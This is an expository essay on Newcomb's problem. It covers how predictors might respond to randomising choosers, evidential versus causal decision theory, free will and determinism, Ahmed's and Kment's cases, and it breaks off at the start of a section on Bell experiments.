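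A predictor who could err might still never do so when players use such a device, but only by luck. If ten earlier players had each tossed a fair coin, the chance of ten correct forecasts would have been 1 in 1,024. But a perfect record is much weaker evidence against slight randomness. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Omega has made 67 correct forecasts in a row. If each of the 67 players had taken one box with probability 0.99, and Omega had always forecast one box, it would have had about a 51 percent chance of that record.

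### Four rules for handling a randomiser

If choosers may randomise, the story has to include a rule for what the predictor does about it. Under any rule, the chooser gets whatever is in the opaque box, plus $1,000 if she takes both. Her expected payoff in dollars is therefore

1,000,000 × P(full) + 1,000 × (1 − p),

where P(full) is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, given her p. The rules differ only in how this probability depends on p.

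In the first endnote of his 1969 paper, Nozick says that if the predictor predicts that you will consciously randomise, it leaves the opaque box empty. The rule isn't limited to random devices, since one of his examples is letting your choice depend on whether the next object you see is blue. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* later printed a shorter version by Nozick, which covers any choice based on "some random event".

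Arbital's entry instead supposes that Omega can predict coin flips. Omega fills the box exactly when the coin will lead the chooser to take one box, so P(full) = p, the probability that the chooser takes one box. The limit on Omega's accuracy no longer applies, because its forecast now depends on how the coin will land.

**Aaronson's rule.** Aaronson's predictor works out p, then puts the million in the box with the same probability p. It doesn't know how the chooser's device will turn out, so in effect it uses a separate device of its own. The chooser's expected payoff is

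1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The three terms on the left are for taking only the opaque box when it is full, taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, and taking both when it is empty. Taking only the opaque box when it is empty also has probability p(1 − p), but it pays nothing, so it has no term.

**A threshold rule.** The predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, and fills the box when p is greater than one half.

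| Rule | P(full) | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | $1,000 | $500 | $490 | $1,000,000 |
| Foreseen device | p | $1,000 | $500,500 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Aaronson's rule | p | $1,000 | $500,500 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold rule | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 |

Under Nozick's rule the predictor can still be perfect, in a sense, without forecasting the coin, because it only has to forecast whether the chooser will take one box, take both or randomise. The rule also discourages randomising, since every randomiser expects less than the $1,000 she could get by taking both boxes. But the rule treats nearly identical choosers very differently. Someone who takes one box with probability 0.999999 has an expected payoff of a tenth of a cent, while someone who is certain to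 take one box gets a million dollars.

Neal calls Nozick's rule "unmotivated". People often randomise deliberately, for example in games. Neal compares the rule to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. According to Arbital's entry, the rule violates "algorithm-independence", roughly the principle that payoffs should depend on what a chooser does, not on how she decides. In Nozick's defence, he only needed to keep coins out of a puzzle about something else. Neal himself thinks that most discussions of the standard problem can ignore randomising, because the usual arguments favour one act or the other outright.

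Aaronson told the student that randomness doesn't fundamentally change the paradox, since the expected payoff is still highest at p = 1. He had made the same argument in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. When a reader objected that the predictor couldn't forecast a coin perfectly, Aaronson replied that it only needs the probabilities. He said the same about quantum events in the brain, though he acknowledged that learning a brain's quantum state might conflict with the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

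His conclusion is right for his own rule, but it doesn't hold for every predictor who knows p. Under the threshold rule, a chooser with p = 0.51 can expect $490 more than someone who is certain to take one box. With p = 0.501 she can expect $499 more. There is no best p, because she can always gain a little by moving closer to one half, yet she loses the million if she reaches it.

The threshold predictor is the more accurate of the two. It forecasts the likelier act, so it reaches the accuracy limit of max(p, 1 − p). Aaronson's predictor is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8, that is 68 percent, compared with 80 percent for the threshold predictor, but the chooser can't gain by randomising against Aaronson's.

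Neal mentions another way to measure a predictor's success when an observer can find out p, the probability that the chooser takes one box. A forecast of one box counts as correct if p is at least one half, and a forecast of both counts as correct if p is at most one half. By this standard the threshold predictor is never wrong, even for a crowd of people with p = 0.51, nearly half of whom take both boxes.

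### If the coin had landed the other way

A foreseen device and Aaronson's rule give the same expected payoff for every p, because that payoff depends only on how often the box is full and how often the chooser takes both boxes. Whether these happen together affects what individual choosers receive, but not the average.

Suppose p is 0.5. If the predictor foresees how the coin lands, half the choosers take only the opaque box and get $1,000,000, and half take both boxes and get $1,000. Under Aaronson's rule, the four possible payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing are equally likely.

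Suppose the coin lands heads, so the chooser takes one box, and she finds the million. She says, "If the coin had landed tails, I would have had $1,001,000." Under Aaronson's rule, she seems right. The box was already full when she tossed the coin, and the predictor filled it without information about how the coin would land. Even someone who doubts that Lucky would have won his bet can accept this, because it only requires holding fixed something that happened before the toss. The evidential conditional gives the same answer. A friend who saw the full box but not the coin could say, "If it landed tails, she has $1,001,000."

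When Omega foresees the coin, the two readings give different answers. The causal counterfactual holds the contents of the box fixed and still gives $1,001,000. But a friend who has seen neither the coin nor the box should say, "If it landed tails, she has $1,000," because Omega would then have foreseen tails and left the box empty. The $1,001,000 that the chooser regrets missing goes to a quarter of players under Aaronson's rule, but to none when Omega foresees the coin.

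In Aaronson's version, how the coin lands is causally independent of the box's contents, and also probabilistically independent of them once p is known. If the predictor can foresee how the coin will land, the probabilistic independence no longer holds. It is then less obvious that we should hold the contents fixed, because the predictor put the million there based on how the coin was going to land.

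### What EDT conditions on

A chooser who randomises can learn two things about herself: the probability p she settles on, and which act the device then selects.

If EDT conditions on p, it uses the payoffs in the table. It then favours p = 1 under Nozick's rule, Aaronson's rule and a foreseen device, and a p just above one half under the threshold rule. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 post, signing as Boaz, suggested a similar view, in which your free will lies in choosing which circuit to run, possibly a probabilistic one, and you then hand that circuit to the predictor. Aaronson agreed. You would want to hand his predictor a circuit that always takes one box.

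EDT can give different advice if it conditions on the final act when p is already known. Suppose the chooser has settled on p = 0.8 and is waiting to learn which act the device will select.

| Rule | Expected payoff given one box | Expected payoff given both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule | $0 | $1,000 |
| Foreseen device | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Aaronson's rule | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Threshold rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

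If the predictor foresees the device's outcome, she still hopes to take one box. Under the other rules, she already knows from p everything the predictor could have known about her act, so the outcome gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Learning that she will take both boxes is then better news than learning that she will take one.

An example of Neal's shows how much EDT's values depend on knowing one's own p. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor tells the groups apart perfectly, so it forecasts one box for everyone in the first group and both boxes for everyone in the second. Its forecasts are correct for 80 percent of the people who take one box and 80 percent of those who take both. An outsider who knows only this record would calculate EDT's values as $800,000 for one box and $201,000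 for both.

But a participant who has decided on p = 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one box, so the forecast was certainly right if her device gives her one box and certainly wrong if it gives her both. For her, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000. A participant with p = 0.2 knows that the opaque box is empty, so her values are $0 and $1,000. EDT therefore favours both boxes for every participant who knows her own p, even though the predictor's record is good enough for EDT to favour one box for anyone who doesn't.

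This violates Neal's condition that nothing a participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given the act she chooses. For cases with randomising, he suggests a weaker condition, that only the overall probability of a correct forecast must stay the same. The example satisfies it, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. But the usual EDT argument for one-boxing depends on the accuracy given each act, so the weaker condition doesn't restore it. Any remaining disagreement between EDT and CDT is about which p to choose.

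CDT's advice is the same under all four rules. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, raising p only reduces the chance of getting the extra $1,000, so CDT recommends p = 0. A follower of CDT would pay nothing for a coin. If she could bind herself to a value of p before the predictor examined her, CDT would use the same payoffs as EDT does when it conditions on p.

### Why ordinary decision theory has no use for a coin

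Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains why standard decision theory never strictly prefers to randomise. If the probability that the box is full stays the same whatever p she picks, the value of randomising is just a weighted average of the values of the two acts:

p × (value of one box) + (1 − p) × (value of both boxes).

Choosing by coin toss gives an average of the two acts' values, which can't be higher than the larger value. It equals the larger value only when the two acts are equally good.

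This reasoning requires that the device be uncorrelated with the state of the world and that the choice of p make no difference to the probabilities of the states. The first condition fails when Omega foresees the coin. The second fails under the threshold rule if we condition on p, because moving from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the probability of a full box from 0 to 1, which is how randomising can beat both certain acts.

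Zollman worries about theories on which agents strictly prefer to randomise, because an agent who learns how the device turned out may think she is worse off than before and want to toss again. This problem arises under the threshold rule. A chooser with p = 0.51 expects $1,000,490 before the toss. If the coin then selects one box, she knows that the million is there and that she could add $1,000 by taking both boxes instead, so both EDT and CDT now favour doing so.

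But if she would always give in to that temptation, she was going to take both boxes however the coin landed. Her real p was 0, and a predictor who understood this would have left the opaque box empty. To profit from the threshold rule, she must be someone who will obey the coin even when obeying it no longer benefits her.

### A predictor that runs three simulations

Neal also describes a predictor against whom randomising is slightly better than one-boxing with certainty, and the chooser doesn't regret the result. He thinks nearly perfect forecasts of people's choices would require detailed simulations of their thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as he assumes, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or a simulation whose decision will determine what goes into the real box.

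With one simulation, the chooser gives probability one half to being the real participant and one half to being the simulation. Neal supposes that she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible, even if she is the simulation herself. Taking one box instead of both costs the real participant $1,000 if the chooser is real and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if the chooser is simulated. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, so even CDT favours it.

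Now suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The real participant and all three simulations use the same p, but each has a separate random device. At least two simulations take one box with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The p³ is the probability that all three take one box. The other term covers the three ways in which exactly two of them can. The real participant's expected payoff is

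u = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

To find the best p, Neal sets the derivative of u to zero:

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0, so p(1 − p) = 1/6,000.

This equation has two solutions, of which p = 0.99983 maximises the payoff. The expected payoff there is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the participant would get by taking one box for certain.

The eight cents arise because, for small chances of taking both boxes, doubling the chance doubles the benefit of randomising but roughly quadruples the cost. A participant with p = 0.99983 takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns her an average of about 17 cents. Each simulation takes both boxes as often as she does, but a single simulation that does so is outvoted by the other two. The real box is empty only when at least two simulations take both, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs her an average of about eight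 cents.

The possible gain from randomising therefore depends on the number of simulations. With one, q equals p, as in Aaronson's rule, and randomising gains nothing. With five, the same calculation gives a best p of about 0.994 and a gain of about $3.87. As the number increases, the majority becomes a more reliable sign of whether p is above one half, so the predictor's behaviour approaches the threshold rule and the possible gain approaches $500.

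Neal also checks whether randomising would look attractive to a participant who doesn't know which of the four she is. She has a one in four chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. She has a three in four chance of being a simulation, in which case her act matters only if the other two simulations split, with probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one box over both is

−1,000 × 1/4 + 1,000,000 × 3/4 × 2p(1 − p).

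This is zero at the same p = 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret either result. If everyone's p were slightly higher, a split would be less likely and taking both boxes would look better, which would push p back down. If p were slightly lower, taking one box would look better. EDT and CDT agree on these values because Neal assumes that her evidence about the others comes from her p, not from her own device's result.

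The formula makes p = 0 stable as well. If the other simulations are certain to take both boxes, one simulation can't change the majority, so taking one box has an expected disadvantage of $250. All four could therefore keep taking both boxes, leaving the real participant with $1,000, and none of them could improve the result by changing her act alone. We can see that p = 0.99983 is far better only by comparing the results when all four use one value of p with the results when they all use another, as Neal's first calculation does.

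The eight-cent gain is trivial and depends on technology that may be impossible, but Neal needs it only to show that randomising can help at all. He takes the result to refute the idea that a person and her simulations should count as one person who must make the same choice everywhere. The gain exists only because the real participant occasionally takes both boxes when most of her simulations take one.

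### When an intermediate probability is best

Sjölander gives a general condition for randomising to be best, which covers Neal's result. Let t = 1 − p be the probability of taking both boxes, and let r(t) be the probability that the predictor forecasts both and leaves the opaque box empty. The expected payoff is

1,000t + 1,000,000(1 − r(t)).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

r′(t) = 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001.

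Here r′(t) is the rate at which the chance of an empty box rises as the chooser becomes more likely to take both. If the rate is always below 0.001, the extra $1,000 outweighs the added risk, and taking both boxes for certain is best. If it is always above 0.001, taking one box for certain is best. An intermediate t can be best only where the rate equals 0.001 and is rising, because if the rate is falling there, the payoff is at a low point.

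For Aaronson's rule and a foreseen device, r(t) = t, so the rate is 1 everywhere and certain one-boxing is best. For Neal's three simulations, r(t) = 3t² − 2t³ and the rate is 6t(1 − t). This equals 0.001 at t = 0.00017, which is Neal's solution, and again at t = 0.99983, which is a low point of the chooser's expected payoff. Under the threshold rule, r(t) stays at 0 until it jumps to 1 at t = 0.5. The rate never equals 0.001, and the chooser does best by getting as close to the jump as she can. Under Nozick's rule, the jump comes as soon as t is above 0, so she gains nothing by randomising.

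Sjölander's condition assumes that the predictor responds the same way to any two decision theories that give the same t. It also answers the question of which decision theory a policy-maker should want people to have if that theory could influence the predictor's forecasts. For a follower of CDT who is already facing the boxes, the rate is zero, so she takes both.

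## Whether a perfect prediction or a coin toss takes away the choice

So far the chooser could pick any p. But she may seem to have no choice if the predictor knows beforehand which boxes she will take, or to give up her choice if she lets a coin decide.

Three people face Newcomb's boxes. The predictor cannot be wrong about anything it can foresee. Ana thinks for an hour and takes one box. Ben resolves to toss a quantum coin and take one box on heads and both on tails. The predictor can foresee that Ben will resolve to do this and follow through, but not how his coin will land. Cara makes the same resolution, but the predictor has foreseen how her coin will land. Both coins land heads, so all three take one box.

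| | Could the predictor forecast the act? | What the person settled |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | To take one box rather than both |
| Ben | No, only the plan to toss and obey | To toss, with what odds, which act goes with which face, and to obey |
| Cara | Yes | To toss, with what odds, which act goes with which face, and to obey |

Ana took one box because of her own reasoning. If she had found the dominance argument more convincing, she would have taken both. Ben had no such reason for taking one box rather than both, because his plan was compatible with either. He could have ignored the coin after it landed, so following it was still something he did, but he didn't control which act following it would require.

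Cara contributed what Ben did. The predictor's foresight affects what she finds in the opaque box, but not how much influence she has over the coin. Readers discussing Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* suggested basing the choice on a last-minute astronomical observation, so that the predictor would have to simulate much more of the universe. That would make prediction harder, but the chooser would have no more control over the stars than over a coin.

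Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, from a research group in the foundations of physics, distinguishes Ben's unpredictability from the kind a thinking person might have. If an automaton bases its choice on a suitable quantum measurement, a perfect predictor of that choice would violate quantum mechanics. A person who thinks creatively is unpredictable because predicting her new idea would require someone to think of it first. But a predictor could simulate her and let the simulation do that.

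On this account, a predictor can forecast Ana's choice only by having a copy of her do the reasoning. Ana still makes a choice rather than merely repeating the copy's, because she doesn't know the copy's answer and reaches her own by weighing the same considerations.

### The argument that reliable prediction excludes freedom

Some people think Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because it asks for a free choice where nobody could make one. They argue that the predictor can be reliable only if something has already settled what the chooser will do. In that case, she has no decision to make, so it makes no sense to ask what she should do. If nothing has settled it, they say, she can surprise the predictor and should take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

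This argument has to allow for harmless predictions. My predicting that you will get out of bed tomorrow doesn't threaten your freedom, because you aren't trying to prove me wrong. But suppose I bet you $100,000 that I can predict each evening which side of the bed you will get out of the next morning, and I am right more than three-quarters of the time for a month. You had a strong reason to be unpredictable, but you couldn't be. According to the argument, this shows that you weren't freely choosing the side.

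This test is flawed because it measures how well someone can randomise. You could pass it by tossing a coin every morning. Ben would pass it too, although he had less say than Ana in whether he took one box or both.

The test also doesn't fit Newcomb's problem very well. If the predictor expects someone to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and she would lose $1,000 by surprising it. She has no reason to prove the predictor wrong, so its success with people like her is no evidence that they lack freedom. Someone it expects to take one box would gain only $1,000 by surprising it.

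Another version of the argument places the decision earlier. Both sides agree that someone who could give the predictor a program beforehand should give it one that takes one box. Perhaps Ana likewise made her real decision when she last thought about such problems before the predictor examined her, and is now only carrying it out.

The argument that Ana doesn't decide in front of the boxes is that earlier events have already settled what she will do. But if the world is deterministic, events before her birth also settled what she would think before the examination, so by the same reasoning she didn't decide then either. The examination only gives the predictor information about Ana. It doesn't take away an ability she had the day before, though it may be a convenient place to draw a line.

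Neal reports that J. L. Mackie made a related argument in 1977, calling it "idle" to ask what to do in Newcomb's problem if your previous character determines your choice. Mackie softened this claim for cases where character influences the choice without determining it, so that the predictor can sometimes be wrong.

In 2010, John Pollock imagined a predictor who examines a gene. He first supposed that the gene only inclines people towards one act or the other before they have fully worked out the problem. He concluded that an informed, rational person should take both boxes and would receive $501,000 on average if the two versions of the gene were equally common. As Neal points out, this isn't Newcomb's problem, because people who take both boxes no longer have reason to expect one of them to be empty. Pollock then considered a predictor who uses a more complex property that predicts what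 people choose even after careful deliberation. He said that this property determines your choice and may force you to take one box, so you only seem to choose voluntarily.

Neal replies that if the property makes your choice involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it. This seems right, and it also applies to the other versions of the argument. If Ana isn't free, that must be because something determines what she does, not because the predictor has found out about it.

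### Being predicted without being compelled

*Compatibilists* hold that people can act freely even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. According to Neal, the philosopher James Joyce explained in 2018 how the conditions of Newcomb's problem are compatible with freedom of choice. Neal requires only that participants be free to reconsider "in the ordinary sense".

A compatibilist can point out that the predictor doesn't restrict Ana's choice. Both boxes are within reach, and nobody will stop her from taking them. If someone had locked the second box to the floor, she would have left with one box whatever she wanted. If the predictor had fallen ill and an assistant had secretly filled the opaque box at random, Ana would have reasoned the same way and taken the same box. The forecast matches her act because the predictor knows how she thinks, but the forecast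 doesn't influence her thinking.

It is harder to say whether Ana could have taken both boxes. If the predictor could not be wrong, she could have done so only if the forecast had been different too. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, distinguishes two kinds of freedom. *Independent* free choice means, roughly, that someone's choice is independent of everything it could not have caused, including earlier forecasts. *Contingent* free choice is weaker and requires only that the person could have acted otherwise, even if a correct forecast would then have been different. According to the paper, independent free choice leads to taking both boxes and contingent free choice leads to taking one.

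The usual argument for two-boxing can make this claim look plausible. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) gives a version in which you should take both boxes because your free will lets you choose independently of the forecast. Neal objects that if this meant *probabilistic* independence, the predictor would have no skill. But the argument needs only *causal* independence, which Ana still has, so she can accept that her freedom is merely contingent and still take both boxes. She needs a decision theory as well as a definition of freedom to work out what to do.

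The neuroscientist Donald MacKay tried to defend free will by considering what happens when a predictor reveals its forecast. If Ana learns that the predictor expects her to take one box, she can take both. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing imagined a program that runs such a tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts.

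MacKay's argument helps explain why Ana can't look up her decision instead of making it. But a three-line program that prints the opposite of any forecast it receives can also make forecasts false, and nobody thinks it has free will. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* similarly objects that MacKay confuses freedom with unpredictability.

### Why chance may not help

*Libertarians* about free will think that people sometimes act freely, and that they could not if the past determined their acts. Their view seems to require some events that the past does not determine. But if chance settles what Ana does, she seems to have no more control over it than Ben has over how his coin lands.

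Peter van Inwagen, who himself rejects compatibilism, illustrated this worry in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing beforehand determines what she will do. She tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state a minute before she did so and lets events unfold again. Sometimes she tells the truth and sometimes she lies. After many replays, the proportion in which she tells the truth settles down, perhaps at around one half.

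When God is about to replay the minute again, whether Alice will lie seems to be a matter of chance, just as it would be if a coin toss in her head decided it. Everything about her before the decision, including her character, motives and reasoning, is the same in the replays where she lies as in those where she doesn't. So nothing about her explains why she lied in one and told the truth in another. The original decision was no different from a replay, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too.

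A libertarian can reply that Alice had her own reasons both for lying and for telling the truth, so whichever she did, she did for reasons she accepted, and nobody forced her. This distinguishes her from someone whose arm twitches at random. Because she acts for reasons, the proportion of replays in which she lies also reflects how honest she is, since an honest person might lie in only one replay out of a hundred. But the reply doesn't answer van Inwagen's question, which was what control Alice has over which set of reasons prevails on a particular occasion.

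Ben has an advantage over Alice here, because he wanted chance to settle the matter. If a parent with one ticket and two children tosses a coin, the parent is responsible for giving each child a fair chance, but not for the elder child's winning. Ben likewise controls his plan to follow the coin. But if chance enters while Alice is deciding, as van Inwagen supposes, she never planned to use it.

*Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* objects that free will based on quantum events looks like "free whim". A reader of Aaronson's lecture asked why a reasonable definition of free will would depend on something you don't control.

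Aaronson developed a more careful view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He thinks it matters whether a machine could scan your brain without destroying it and then forecast what you will do, though he doesn't claim that unpredictability is all there is to free will, and he sets aside the more metaphysical questions. Many people who are untroubled by determinism in the abstract might feel differently about their freedom if they could read a correct prediction of last week's decisions that had been sealed before they made them.

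We don't know how Ben's coin will land, but we know the odds. The same is true of when a radioactive atom will decay, and nobody thinks this gives the atom free will. Aaronson asks whether people could be unpredictable in a stronger sense, so that nobody could even find the right probabilities for their choices. He calls this *Knightian* freedom, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties without them.

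Aaronson suggests that this uncertainty might come from quantum states that have survived undisturbed since the early universe and that nobody could measure without changing them. If brains amplify the effects of these states, a predictor might be unable to learn enough about a person to give reliable odds. Aaronson says he is sceptical of this picture. If it is right, though, no predictor could present Ana with the usual version of Newcomb's problem, or even follow Aaronson's own rule for filling the box, which requires knowing p.

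Ana has no more control over a quantum state left over from the early universe than Ben has over his coin. At most, Knightian uncertainty would stop other people from knowing in advance what Ana will do. That would matter a great deal to someone who thinks this kind of privacy is part of being free, but a compatibilist would say that Ana is just as free without it.

### A bet on whether the past has settled your choice

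The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which determinism affects what someone should do, even if it doesn't affect whether she is free. In his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on the proposition that the past determined that she would now take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Suzie wins $10 | Suzie loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Suzie wins $1 | Suzie loses $10 |

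Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine all her acts, and also that she acts freely. If she takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Under EDT, Bet 1 has a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

CDT treats P like the contents of the opaque box, because P is about the past. Let q be Suzie's probability for P. CDT's values are

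U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever q is, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie is certain to lose.

This happens because of how CDT evaluates the act Suzie doesn't perform. Suppose she in fact takes Bet 2. In the closest worlds where she takes Bet 1, on Lewis's ranking, the past is the same and a small breach of our laws changes her act. P is still true there, because that past and *our* laws together imply that she takes Bet 2. So she would have won $10. But Suzie is certain that our laws hold, so she is certain that she will never collect it.

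The trouble here comes from holding fixed what the act doesn't influence. As *Decision-making under determinism* describes the problem, you have no causal control over the past or the laws, but in a deterministic world they together determine what you do. So we can't hold both fixed and still suppose that you do something else.

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. His argument requires that CDT recommends Bet 1, that Bet 2 is the right choice, and that CDT ought to advise someone in Suzie's position at all. Critics have questioned each of these claims.

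Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that the loose wording of P makes Ahmed's verdict seem more obvious than it is. If P is only the claim that the past is such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2, she can arguably make it false by taking Bet 1. CDT would then recommend Bet 2 as well. Something similar happens if Billy settles the bets by watching which one Suzie takes and inferring whether P is true. Her winnings then depend on her act, which she controls, rather than on the distant past.

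For a real conflict, P must be about the state of the world at some past time, and the payment must depend on that state. Ahmed's more precise version uses Christmas Day in 10 million BC as that time. Schwarz thinks this version looks very much like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world in the role of a forecast. It would be good news for Suzie if the "forecast" was Bet 2, but she can't do anything about it, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way. Insofar as Schwarz has an intuition, he favours Bet 1, but he is also tempted to say there is no fact about what she should do.

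Cian Dorr gave a different account of counterfactuals in 2016. He holds that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the whole past would have been slightly different. On that account, P would have been false if Suzie had taken Bet 1, so a version of CDT that uses these counterfactuals recommends Bet 2. Schwarz objects that Suzie still wouldn't have *brought about* the different past, so it is unclear why that difference should count in favour of an act.

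Schwarz is more troubled by another of Ahmed's cases. You have strong evidence for a deterministic theory of the laws, you must either affirm or deny it, and you care only about telling the truth. Suppose the theory is true and you affirm it. Denying it instead would have required a small breach of those laws, so the theory would have been false and your denial true. Now suppose the theory is true and you deny it. By the same reasoning, the theory would have been false if you had affirmed it, so your affirmation would have been false too. CDT therefore never ranks affirming the theory above denying it, however strong your evidence is.

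### Letting an undetermined device take the bet

Now suppose that a quantum device selects Suzie's bet and she can't interfere. The past hasn't determined that she will take Bet 2, so P is false even if the device selects Bet 2. She would lose $1 on Bet 1 and $10 on Bet 2. Bet 1 is better according to both EDT and CDT, because her act is no longer evidence about P.

An ordinary coin wouldn't have this effect if it obeys deterministic laws. In that case, the past determined how the coin would land and therefore which bet Suzie would take. If the coin selects Bet 2, P is true.

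| How Suzie's bet comes about | Result of Bet 1 | Result of Bet 2 | Average with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deterministic coin | −$1 | $1 | $0 |
| An undetermined device | −$1 | −$10 | −$5.50 |

The difference depends on whether the past settled the outcome. Suzie's ignorance doesn't explain it, because she might be equally unable to foresee either device's outcome.

The undetermined device removes the conflict between EDT and CDT only once it is selecting the bet. If Suzie can choose whether to use it, EDT ranks taking Bet 2 herself first ($1), taking Bet 1 herself second (−$1) and using the device last (−$5.50). CDT holds q fixed and values the device at 11q − 5.5, halfway between the two bets. Both theories would therefore reject the device, EDT in favor of Bet 2 and CDT in favor of Bet 1.

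### Deciding as if the past may have settled the matter

Joyce defended CDT in 2016 by questioning whether someone in Suzie's position has a real choice. He discussed a variant in which you are highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic theory is true. If the theory is true, only one act is compatible with the past and the laws. Joyce concluded that while deliberating you should consider only what would happen if the theory were false, and so should take the equivalent of Bet 1.

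Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that ignoring every possibility in which the past settles your act could be disastrous. Suppose you must bet for or against determinism. A bet for determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against it costs you $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins you $1 if it is false. You are almost certain that determinism is true, but if you ignored those possibilities, you would bet against it to win the $1.

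Kment thinks the past might determine someone's act by determining that she makes a genuine decision. He takes no position on whether she would be free, but he argues that whether the past determines her act affects how she should decide.

Kment's central idea is to hold fixed everything your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of these facts. If Suzie takes Bet 1, and doing so is compatible with the past and with deterministic laws, P must be false. Kment's rule therefore gives Bet 1 a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of 1, as EDT does.

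More generally, the rule agrees with EDT if you are certain that facts beyond your influence settle your act, and with CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you aren't sure, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

U(A) = w × (EDT's value if your act is determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if it isn't).

The weight w is your probability that your act is determined, *given* that A is compatible with the facts you can't affect.

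In another of Kment's examples, someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 0.4 probability of heads, and you don't know how it landed. Let P now be the proposition that the past determined that you would keep your arm down. Raising your arm wins you $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins you $1 only if P is true and the coin landed tails. You are certain that determinism is true, and how the coin landed is independent of what you do.

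CDT recommends raising your arm, because either of two facts about the past would then be enough to win. But if you raise it, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If you keep it down, P is true, and you win with probability 0.6. Kment's rule uses these two probabilities and recommends keeping your arm down. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson try to repair CDT by ignoring results that your act could produce only by breaking the laws. That would solve the problem with Suzie's bets, but it doesn't help here, because the coin allows you to win or lose with either act without breaking the laws.

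Under this rule, what you should do in Newcomb's problem depends on whether you think your act is determined. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate and you think there is an even chance that the million is in the opaque box. If you are certain that your act is undetermined, you should take both boxes, because taking both has an expected value of $501,000 and taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $500,000. If you are certain that your act is determined, you should take only the opaque box, because that is now worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

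The values jump even if the two situations are almost alike. You might think that the past gave one of your options a chance of 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999. Under Kment's rule, you should take both boxes in all these cases, and switch to one box only when you become certain that the chance was 1. Kment replies that we should expect this jump if we evaluate each act on the assumption that it was possible. As long as the past leaves both acts possible, this assumption gives you no information about the boxes. Once you are certain that the past settled your act, assuming that one-boxing was possible amounts to assuming that you do it. This explains the jump, but anyone who doubts the rule can still count the jump against it.

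In practice, few people are certain either way. Let d be your probability that the past settles your act, and suppose that it would be equally likely to settle on either one. One-boxing is compatible with the past and the laws if your act is undetermined, with probability 1 − d, or if the past determined that you would one-box, with probability d/2. The weight is therefore

w = (d/2) / (1 − d/2) = d/(2 − d),

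and it is the same for taking both boxes. With the values above, one box has an advantage of $979,000 if your act is determined and a disadvantage of $1,000 if it isn't. One-boxing is therefore better when

979,000d > 1,000(2 − 2d),

which means that d must be greater than about 0.00204. If you give even a 1 in 490 chance to the past having settled your act, Kment's rule tells you to take one box. Anyone who accepts his treatment of Suzie's bets will find it hard to remain a two-boxer without being very confident that the world isn't deterministic.

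### What physicists mean by a free choice

Physicists also make an assumption about free choice in *Bell experiments*, which test whether particles could carry predetermined results for experimenters' measurements. The experiments are named after John Bell, who published the underlying theorem in 1964.

In a simple version, a source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses setting 1 or setting 2 and gets the answer "yes" or "no". A round succeeds if the answers agree, unless both laboratories choose setting 2, in which case they must differ.

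Suppose that each particle carries a fixed answer for each setting, and that neither laboratory's choice can affect the other's particle. Let A₁ and A₂ be the answers that one particle carries, and B₁ and B₂ the answers that the other carries. To succeed with every combination of settings, the particles would need

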